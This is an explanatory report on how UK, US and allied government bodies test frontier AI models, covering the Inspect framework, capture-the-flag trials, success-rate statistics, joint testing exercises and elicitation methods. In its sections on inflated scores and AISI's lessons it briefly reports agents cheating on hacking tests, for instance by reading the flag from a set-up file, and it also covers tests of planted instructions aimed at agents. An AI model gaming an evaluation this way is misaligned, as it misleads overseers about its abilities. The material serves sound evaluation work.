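# How government AI testers run evaluations: published lessons on elicitation, statistics and reliability

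## Who tests AI models for governments, and how a test works

An AI evaluation is a test in which a model attempts a set of tasks under fixed conditions and receives a score. Developers evaluate their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up technical bodies to run evaluations as outsiders. These bodies mostly test the most capable systems, called frontier models, and focus on abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking or work with dangerous pathogens. They have also published a good deal about testing itself, much of it about how scores can be wrong.

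### The institutions

The British government founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to succeed its Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it no regulatory powers. AISI does not certify systems as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Developers give it access to unreleased models under voluntary arrangements. According to UK AISI's *Blog*, the institute had started pre-release testing by February 2024, tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models later that year, and reached agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. AISI also tests open-weight models, which it can do without the developer's cooperation because anyone can download their trained parameters.

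Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published work about testing. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the Trump administration's term for AI. Its responsibilities include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation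 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

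The public now sees less of this work. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. By November the centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The halt was not complete, as the centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after its release in mid-June and published a joint assessment with AISI of another, Kimi K3, in July. Guidance on method has also continued, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, invites comment on a draft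 about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. The White House has meanwhile prepared separate voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, but in August it had yet to explain what metrics it would use, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the two bodies with their counterparts elsewhere. It started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members adopted the present name and made the UK their coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best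 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members run the Network's tests, so its testing depends on which models they can access. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Network also writes shared guidance, most recently *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

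### One trial from start to finish

Many of AISI's frontier evaluations run on Inspect, a software framework that the institute released as open source in May 2024. Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test models independently of the developers, also build evaluations on it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*: a dataset of problems, usually with the correct answers; a solver, which produces an answer to each problem; and a scorer, which grades the answers. The solver can be a single call to a model, but government testers are often interested in agents, which work through a problem over many steps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as typically consisting of at least one model and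 a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act.

An invented trial shows how the parts of a test fit together. In it, a model attempts a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the player has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a simulated system. The settings follow *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, whose agent had a Linux machine, five tools and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

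The task consists of two files, an encrypted note and the small program that encrypted it, and a paragraph of instructions telling the agent that the note contains a flag. The task's author deliberately made the encryption weak. The program derives its key from the time it ran, which the note's timestamp reveals. The dataset also holds the correct flag, which the agent cannot see.

Inspect starts a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and copies the two files into it. The scaffold then sends the model a message about its role and its tools, followed by the instructions. The tools are a command line, a Python interpreter, a disassembler and a decompiler (which turn a finished program back into code a person can read), and a tool for submitting flags. The model runs outside the sandbox and produces only text. When that text contains a request for a tool, Inspect sends the command into the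 sandbox. The scaffold adds the output to the conversation, and the model takes its next step. UK AISI counts this separation between the model and the sandbox among Inspect's distinguishing features.

In this trial the model first lists the files. It then runs the decompiler on the program and finds a string in the output that looks like a flag. It submits the string, which the author planted as a decoy, and the tool rejects it. The model returns to the decompiled code, works out that the key depends on the clock, and writes a Python script to rebuild the key from the timestamp. The script fails because it assumes the wrong time zone. A second version tries each time zone in turn, and one of them opens the note. The model has made 31 tool calls by the time it submits the flag inside.

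The scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model before every step, so the total token count grows much faster than the conversation. By the end, the conversation is about 40,000 tokens long, but the model has read and written about 620,000 tokens in total, a quarter of its budget. If the model had not submitted the correct flag, the trial would have continued until the budget ran out or the conversation outgrew the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Inspect keeps a full record of messages, tool calls and results, called the transcript. The scorer compares the submission with the correct flag and records a 1 for success.

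That score of 1 depends on the rules. The agent could submit any number of flags, as in the study that supplied the settings. The capture-the-flag example in UK AISI's *Tutorial* allows three submissions and stops the trial after 30 messages. The same run would have counted as a failure under those limits.

### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

A score can understate a model's ability. If the evaluators had left out the decompiler, the model would have had to work from raw machine instructions and might never have found the weakness. With a budget of 300,000 tokens, the model would have run out of tokens before the second script. A model may also score zero because its safeguards make it refuse a task that looks like hacking, which leaves its skill unmeasured. This gives testers one reason to want versions with the safeguards removed.

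Software bugs have the same effect and are harder to spot. The change log in UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which covers a set of capture-the-flag tasks from Google DeepMind, records one that was fixed in April 2026. When a content filter repeatedly cut off the model's replies, the old default scaffold could loop until the trial reached its message limit, which would have looked like the agent's failure to anyone who checked only the scores.

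Other faults make a model look more capable than it is. Its training data may include a published solution to the exercise. An agent with internet access may look up the answer. Agents also cheat, for instance by reading the flag from a set-up file that the exercise's author forgot to hide. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Grading can be too lenient as well. The scorer in Inspect's capture-the-flag example passes any submission that contains the flag, so an agent could pass by submitting a list of fifty candidate strings without knowing which was right. For free-text answers, Inspect offers AI graders, which are language models that score a model's output. UK AISI explains that the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator chooses a different grader.

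Bugs can raise scores too. UK AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* records that the software for a public set of hacking tasks applied a limit meant for the agent's turns to the number of flags it could submit. Extra guesses and a looser limit on turns would, if anything, have raised the score. The maintainers fixed the bug in May 2026.

For officials who want to know whether a model is dangerous, an understated score is usually more worrying than an overstated one, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. But an overstated score can lead to restrictions that the model does not warrant, and it can make a later, more capable model look like no improvement.

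### Success rates and their uncertainty

Repeating a trial reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't fix any of these faults. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A thousand runs without the decompiler would give a very precise estimate, but only of how the model performs without it.

Suppose the evaluators run the encrypted-note task 20 times, each time in a fresh sandbox, and the agent finds the flag in 12 of them. The success rate is 12/20, or 60%. The standard error measures how far a rate of this kind typically strays from the agent's true rate through luck alone. A single trial that ends in success or failure has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result, with the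 observed rate standing in for the unknown p:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = √0.012 ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percentage points.

A rough 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of its centre. Here it runs from 39% to 81%. The 95% means that if many teams each ran 20 trials and built their intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 39% and 81%.

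A credible interval does give the probability that the true rate lies within it, but the analyst must first choose a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the trials. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 12 successes in 20 trials give a 95% credible interval of about 38% to 78%. This is close to the confidence interval because the prior contains so little information. The two intervals can differ considerably when the prior contains more, or in hierarchical models such as AISI's HiBayES, where the estimate for each task also draws on results from related tasks.

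The rough formula is misleading when the observed success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If the agent fails all 20 trials, the observed rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as though success were impossible. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

Small numbers of tasks cause a similar problem. UK AISI reports a success rate of 0.818 ± 0.116 for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the 3CB hacking tasks with one run, which is consistent with nine successes in eleven tasks. One fewer success would have lowered the rate to 0.73, the average in the benchmark's original paper.

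All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and whether they are depends on what the evaluators want to know. Twenty fresh runs of the encrypted-note task are independent evidence about that task but poor evidence about hacking tasks in general, because every run has the same planted weakness and depends on what the model happens to know about it.

Suppose a test has ten tasks with 20 trials each, and the agent always solves six tasks and never solves the other four. Pooling the results gives 120 successes in 200 trials, again 60%, and the formula with n = 200 yields a standard error of only 3.5 points. But once the agent has solved a task a few times, further successes on it provide almost no information about tasks outside the test. For estimating performance on those tasks, the evaluators have only ten observations, so the standard error is about 15.5 points. NIST's guidance on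 benchmark statistics, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The evaluators in this example would need more tasks to make their estimate for the wider population more precise, because extra trials on the same ten would hardly help.

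## What governments learned by testing the same models together

A single team cannot easily tell how much its results depend on its choice of tasks, tools and rules. When two teams test the same model, a difference in their results may show that one of those choices matters. Government institutes have run joint tests since late 2024, at first to assess new models before release and later to study testing methods.

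### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. Although they published the results together, the institutes worked in parallel and ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

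US AISI and UK AISI (2024) kept this arrangement for o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and findings. Their December 2024 report covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. AISI did not publish its biology results.

Both institutes used the same simple kind of agent, which ran one command at a time in a Linux sandbox and received the output before issuing the next. Its tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, plus a decompiler for hacking tasks.

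The institutes ran ten trials of most tasks. In the American hacking tests, a trial ended when the agent submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages, each with one tool call. The institutes set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1. At that setting, a model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, whereas at 0 it always picks the most likely one. They chose 1 because it had worked best in simple preliminary tests.

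The institutes did not publish a total cost. They spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and warned that the results might therefore understate what the models could do with more attempts or a better agent. On 33 questions about molecular cloning, o1 matched human experts when the American team took the model's most frequent answer over 20 trials. The team did not repeat this on a set of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences because it was too expensive.

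For comparison, the institutes tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's earlier o1-preview, and GPT-4o. The table shows the American institute's results on Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 45.0% ± 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% ± 6.9 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
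| o1-preview | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% ± 6.5 | 32.5% ± 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% ± 5.8 | 27.5% ± 7.1 |

The ranges extend one standard error either way, so they are about half as wide as 95% confidence intervals. The institutes calculated the standard errors from the variation between tasks, dividing the standard deviation across N tasks by √(N − 1). o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once, which gives a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points. The standard error for its average success rate was 7.1 points, but would have been only 2.4 if the institutes had treated all 400 trials as independent. The institutes pointed out that the ranges still leave out the effect of changing the agent's design.

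The newer Sonnet and o1 attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved every task that Sonnet solved plus four more. This is stronger evidence of o1's lead than their overlapping ranges suggest. But if the two models were equally capable, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight, so the lead is only suggestive.

The two models ranked in the opposite order on AISI's tests, which used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private. Of the tasks that AISI's experts rated at technical non-expert level, the newer Sonnet solved 90% at least once and o1 solved 79%, a gap AISI considered within the margin of error. Someone who had seen only the American results might have concluded that o1 was better at hacking, but publishing both sets made it clear that the ranking depended on the tasks.

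At least one mistake got through even with a second institute involved. The report's summary gives o1's result on AISI's 13 harder "apprentice" tasks as 46%, but its detailed findings give 36%. The summary is probably right, because six successes out of 13 is 46% and no whole number of successes gives 36%.

The institutes also listed limits of both sets of tests. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. These problems may help explain why o1 succeeded in only 24% of trials on a set of tasks with faulty tools, against 73% for o1-preview. The same scaffold may suit some models better than others, and models given the same number of messages can cost different amounts to run. AISI tried only one type of agent and declined to estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

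### AISI's lessons from its first year

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published two months before the o1 report, describes what the institute learned from a year of testing. The main practical problem was time, so the paper proposes testing in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, and a surprising result would trigger one to two weeks of closer work, with more elicitation and some probing by experts. If that also raised concerns, full expert testing and perhaps studies with human participants would follow over several weeks.

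The tiers were an aim rather than settled practice. One weakness is that if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts the more careful ones. AISI listed as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for those from the next.

The other lessons concerned preparation and access. Before receiving a model, AISI wrote down its methods, scoring rules and the expected form of its headline claims, which is called preregistration. It left the final prompts open because testers can tune them only once they have the model. It wanted developers to provide enough time, technical discussions, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further), and a version without safeguards.

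Later work has changed several of these lessons:

- **Elicitation.** In 2024 AISI kept the tasks it used for tuning an agent separate from those it used for the final score. Its structured protocol of July 2025 developed this into a three-way split.
- **Compute.** The o1 tests gave every model the same number of messages. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that raising such caps changes measured ability. The 2024 results already contained a hint of this, since o1 kept solving new Cybench tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off.
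- **Number of trials.** AISI's optstop tool, which it released between July and September 2026, replaces a fixed number of trials with a rule that continues testing where uncertainty is high.
- **Scoring.** In 2024 AISI valued capture-the-flag tasks partly because a computer can check the flag. After finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, it can no longer treat a correct flag as sufficient proof of skill.

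The o1 tests show why the first of these changes was needed. The testers tuned the agent on a development set and ran the full tests. They then noticed remaining problems, returned to the development set and reran the full tests, so the first full run influenced the agent that produced the final scores. For AISI's software tests, the development set consisted of variants of the test tasks. Both practices could have raised the scores slightly, although fixing a broken tool is less of a concern than tuning a prompt to particular questions.

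Preregistration has lasted better. The Network's guidance of July 2026 still describes it as best practice.

### The international exercise on agents

Other institutes had meanwhile begun joint tests, mainly to study method. In the first, a small exercise in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three public benchmarks, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Two of the benchmarks were probably saturated, which the teams accepted because they wanted to learn about the process. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that minor differences in method affected the results. A second exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025),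 compared results across languages.

The third exercise tested agents. Nine members of the Network took part, not including the United States, according to UK AISI's July 2025 announcement, *International joint testing exercise*. The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. Singapore led the exercise's strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on hacking.

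#### Fraud and leaks

The first strand tested two models on 156 tasks in English and on translations of those tasks into eight other languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to send stolen money did no damage. Depending on the task, an agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a harmful instruction planted in material it was reading, or safely completed an innocent but risky task. The stronger model passed 46% of the time on average and the weaker one 23%.

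These pass rates reflect both safety and skill. Canada's team found that both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English on some tasks, and suspected that the models were worse at following the instructions in Farsi. If so, the models would become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's team concluded that pass rates should be read separately for each type of task.

Human annotators and two AI graders assessed the same transcripts. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a grader sometimes counted it as a pass because the harm was incomplete.

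The human labels were not entirely consistent either. On the 25 innocent tasks in English, Australia's appendix gives the weaker model a pass rate of 12% (three passes), while Japan's gives 28% (seven). The exercise reported only one run for each model and language, so the difference probably comes from how the teams labelled the transcripts or handled unclear cases. Readers would not have seen this uncertainty if only one institute had published a figure.

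#### Hacking

AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests in the second strand, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The tests used two openly released models, which the paper calls Model E and Model F, and two sets of capture-the-flag tasks: the 40 in Cybench and 79 generally easier ones in InterCode. The baseline was ten trials per task at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to a command line and Python. The testers first ran this baseline to check that their systems were consistent, then divided up the variations, changing one setting at a time.

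| What varied | Values compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Cybench, InterCode | Largest effect on success |
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Higher values hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F |
| Prompt | Standard, two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | No clear effect in the main analysis |
| Tools | Both, no Python tool, no command-line tools | No clear effect in the main analysis, but much higher token use |
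| Token budget | 2.5 million, 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of trials | Up to ten | Uncertainty levelled off after about five |

The main analysis used HiBayES, AISI's hierarchical model. Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that so few settings mattered. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of trials on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. This difference between benchmarks was far larger than the effect of changing any setting.

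The lack of a clear effect from removing tools is less informative than it looks, because the testers removed a tool only from the scaffold and left Python and the command line installed in the sandbox. Agents without the Python tool could still run Python from the command line, and agents without the command-line tool could reach the command line through Python. On InterCode, losing the Python tool increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The experiment therefore measured how well agents work around a missing tool, and with a tighter budget the workaround could have made them fail more tasks.

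The prompt result warrants similar caution. Model E's average on InterCode fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either alternative prompt. HiBayES found no significant effect, but the exercise covered only two models and two alternative prompts, and the intervals were wide, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

Temperature had the clearest effect of any setting, but the paper is inconsistent about which model it affected. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures, and its average score on InterCode fell by 39% between 0.55 and 1.15. In the list of key findings, the model that declined is Model F. The experiment cannot show whether the models themselves respond differently to temperature, because their other sampling settings also differed. Model F could choose only from its 64 most likely tokens at each step, and a further limit excluded the least likely of those,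 which may have protected it from the effects of a high temperature. Model E had no such limits.

### When testers share the same error

Two faults in InterCode show the limits of joint testing. In Task 79, the instructions told the agent to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blamed this mistake for four failures in ten trials. In Task 7, the agent had to download a file from a website that the sandbox could not find, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed that task in all ten trials.

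Comparing scores between institutes would not have revealed either fault if every institute had used the same files and the same sandbox. Suppose each institute's estimate contains a shared error b and an error of its own, e. The average over k institutes is then wrong by

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k.

Averaging results from more institutes reduces the effect of each institute's own error (e₁, e₂ and so on) but leaves the shared error b unchanged. Comparing two institutes' results doesn't reveal b either, because it cancels out and leaves a difference of e₁ − e₂. Institutes can therefore agree closely even when they have all used the same broken task.

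The exercise had several possible sources of shared error. The institutes used Inspect, and AISI suggested the code that connected it to the models. The version of Cybench and its agents came from CAISI, although the United States did not participate. Sharing removes accidental differences between teams, and when one team fixes a bug, it is fixed for all of them. But analysts found the faults in Tasks 7 and 79 by examining transcripts. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 40% of failed trials for Model F and 13% for Model E. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, so the figures do not show how many failures the problems caused.

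In the o1 tests, AISI and its American counterpart used different hacking tasks, so a broken task in one set could not affect results from the other. But almost any difference between the two sets could have caused a gap between their results. Both institutes also used the same agent design, so any weakness in it could have lowered both scores.

Joint testing therefore improves reliability most when the teams share some parts of a test and keep others separate. If each institute had also run the other's tasks with its own agent, it would have been clearer whether a gap came from the tasks or the agents. That would have been a lot of work, especially in the short period before a model's release.

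### What the Network agrees on

The Network has tried to turn this experience into common practice. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should set a clear objective before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and report each evaluation separately, with main findings non-specialists can understand. They should estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They should also check quality, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. Elicitation should match the purpose of the test, which may be to find a model's best performance or to estimate its performance in ordinary use.

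These principles leave many decisions to the evaluator, and none sets a minimum number of trials or an acceptable margin of error. CAISI (2026) called the agreement a "preliminary consensus" and noted that it reflected much of the centre's own work, including its draft guidance on benchmarks.

Members left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
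- What should evaluators prioritise when money, time and staff are limited?
- How much should they publish, given that details can help others to reproduce dangerous abilities?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test complete AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

By July, three members had published answers to some of these, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommended that evaluators first ask which decision a result will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as hazardous datasets and ways to defeat safeguards. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argued for more work on complete systems because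 those are what people use.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first best-practice document that month. The document includes a checklist for elicitation and distinguishes between producing answers and grading them. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers by the same rules, but whether the models should also receive the same prompts and settings depends on what the test is meant to measure. Identical prompts suit a test of how models respond to a particular prompt, but they can be unfair in a test of what each model can do at its best.

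For tuning, the guidance suggests three separate groups of tasks: two to five for early exploration, 70–80% of the total for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. On a small benchmark, this leaves few tasks for the final score. A quarter of Cybench is ten tasks, and a success rate of 45% on ten tasks has a standard error of about 16 points, twice that for all 40. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. For small benchmarks, building separate tuning tasks, as AISI did for its hacking tests of o1, leaves more of the benchmark for the final score.

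Other advice covers differences that can arise between teams that believe they are testing the same model. Companies that host a model may run a compressed version or limit how much text it can handle, so evaluators should record which provider they used. They should also keep complete logs, including those of any AI grader, and note the exact version of the test code. Even with the temperature set to zero, answers can vary because of how a provider groups requests on its servers.

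The guidance recommends detecting badly hosted models by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This can catch real faults, but testers who look for bugs only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Looking just as hard for bugs when the scores match would reduce this problem.

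The guidance leaves some questions open, including whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output does not mention it. It also does not cover how to interpret results or the problems specific to testing agents, such as scaffold design and reliability. Members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of work.

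## How scaffolds, tools and prompts change what a test measures

In 2024, neither government team could say how much better the models would have done with a better agent. Answering that takes elicitation, the evaluators' term for adding prompts, tools, software and computing power after training to bring out more of a model's ability. Late that year, UK AISI offered to buy or license agent scaffolds from outsiders, with a deadline of 14 December, so that its tests would not underestimate what models could do. On 16 July 2025, it published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which presents a checklist for its own researchers. They had found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another, which made it hard to build on earlier results.

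### Five ways to get more out of a model

The prompt is the easiest part to change. Evaluators can tell a model to plan before it acts, or to break a task into parts. In chain-of-thought prompting, they ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers. This made a large difference to models from around 2022, but later models such as o1 do this without being prompted to.

Tools can add abilities that no prompt can. In the encrypted-note trial, the model could correct its script only because it could run the script and see it fail.

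Evaluators can also generate several answers and choose the best. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The benefit depends on recognising the correct answer. That is easy when the answer is a flag that either works or doesn't, but a beginner who reads five versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which to follow. For short answers, the most common one is often a good choice, and the American institute used this method when it tested o1 on cloning questions. For longer answers, a second model can rate the candidates.

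The scaffold sets the order in which all this happens. In a simple design called ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds may save notes for later steps or prompt the model to revise its work.

The last technique has several copies of a model work together, for instance by criticising one another's answers. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one such scaffold, Triframe. Before every action, one copy suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group compares and rates the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. It therefore also selects the best of several answers, and each step takes many calls to the model.

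### The protocol as an experiment

AISI's checklist treats a change to an agent as an experiment that starts with a baseline. If a team thinks a better command-line tool and a longer prompt would help its agent solve more hacking tasks, the baseline is the old agent running the same model on the same tasks. A model with no tools would be a poor baseline, because almost any scaffold looks impressive by comparison.

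The checklist also asks researchers to specify which type of analysis they will use. For example, the team might compare average success rates at a fixed token budget. If it instead looked at several measures afterwards and reported the one with the biggest improvement, it would probably exaggerate the gain.

The next step is a pilot study on a few tasks, mainly to catch gross failures such as a tool that returns nothing. METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which evaluators can easily fix and which do not reflect a real limit on ability, from "real" ones that have no obvious fix. A submission tool that rejects a correct flag because of a stray space causes a spurious failure. An agent that never notices that an encryption key depends on the clock has probably reached a real limit. A hint about clocks would get it past the obstacle, but the score would then partly measure the evaluators'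 insight. METR's guidelines therefore leave real failures uncorrected in the final test.

The team then adjusts the agent on one set of tasks and measures the result on another. AISI's checklist covers two problems with this split. The first is leakage. Two tasks by the same author may share a weakness, so tuning on one amounts to practising for the other. The second is that the sets can differ too much. If the tuning tasks involve websites and the test tasks involve encryption, a useful improvement to the agent may not show up in the final score.

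Researchers at AISI also report negative results, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which settings they discarded and why. Readers can also use these records to see how many versions a team tried before it found a good one.

The checklist calls for researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, but AISI treats its advice on the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. Two teams could follow the same protocol and get different scores because one is more skilled at writing prompts.

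### A worked example with 40 tasks

Suppose the team divides 40 hacking tasks at random into 20 for tuning and 20 for the final test, and runs each task once. The old agent solves eight tasks in each half, or 40%. The team tries ten new versions on the tuning tasks and keeps the best, which solves 14, or 70%. That version solves ten of the test tasks, or 50%. The gain is 30 percentage points on the tuning tasks but only 10 on the test tasks.

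Luck could account for much of the difference. If none of the ten versions were better than the old agent, and each had a 40% chance of solving each task, the standard error of one version's score would be about 11 points, as in the encrypted-note example.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten versions would therefore score about 40 + 1.54 × 11 ≈ 57%. A team that tuned and tested on the same tasks would, on average, report a 17-point gain from changes that had no effect. With a hundred versions, the best would score about two-thirds.

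The rest of the inflation comes from changes that do help, but only on the tuning tasks. For example, prompting the agent to check timestamps is useful if several of those tasks depend on the clock.

The 20 test tasks avoid both problems as long as the team does not resume tuning after seeing the results, which the testers of o1 did.

Testing on separate tasks removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose there are 20 test tasks, and the new agent solves four that the old one failed and fails two that the old one solved. Each task counts as +1, −1 or 0, so the average change is 0.1 and the variance is 6/20 − 0.1² = 0.29. The standard error is √(0.29 / 20) ≈ 0.12. A gain of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 12 is compatible with no improvement.

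### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

In its post, AISI justifies the effort it puts into elicitation partly by reporting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. The wording closely matches Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of a December 2023 paper with the same title.

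Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted improvements on different benchmarks into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a technique improves the performance of a model trained with compute C. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to perform as well, the gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues used results from earlier papers instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with some technique beat a larger model without it. For example, on two sets of maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to using about 540/62 ≈ 9 times as much training compute.

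| Technique | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Several, including maths | Over 9 | About 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
| A second model choosing from 100 answers | Maths word problems | Over 26 | About 200 times higher |
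| LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | Programming | Over 10 | About 80 times higher |

Most of the techniques in the paper had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Many of these figures were minimum estimates, so the true gains may have been higher. The gain also depended heavily on the task and could fall below 5. For instance, fine-tuning a model to use tools gave no significant improvement in translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

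Some of the estimates were uncertain. On one set of questions, two OpenAI models scored 15 points apart, and one had used about ten times more training compute than the other. LATS scored 39 points more than a ReAct agent. If ten times more compute always adds 15 points, LATS's gain is equivalent to using about 400 times more training compute (10^(39/15)), but that relationship is based on two data points. The PaLM figure was probably too high, because Google had trained the larger version on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with more recent models.

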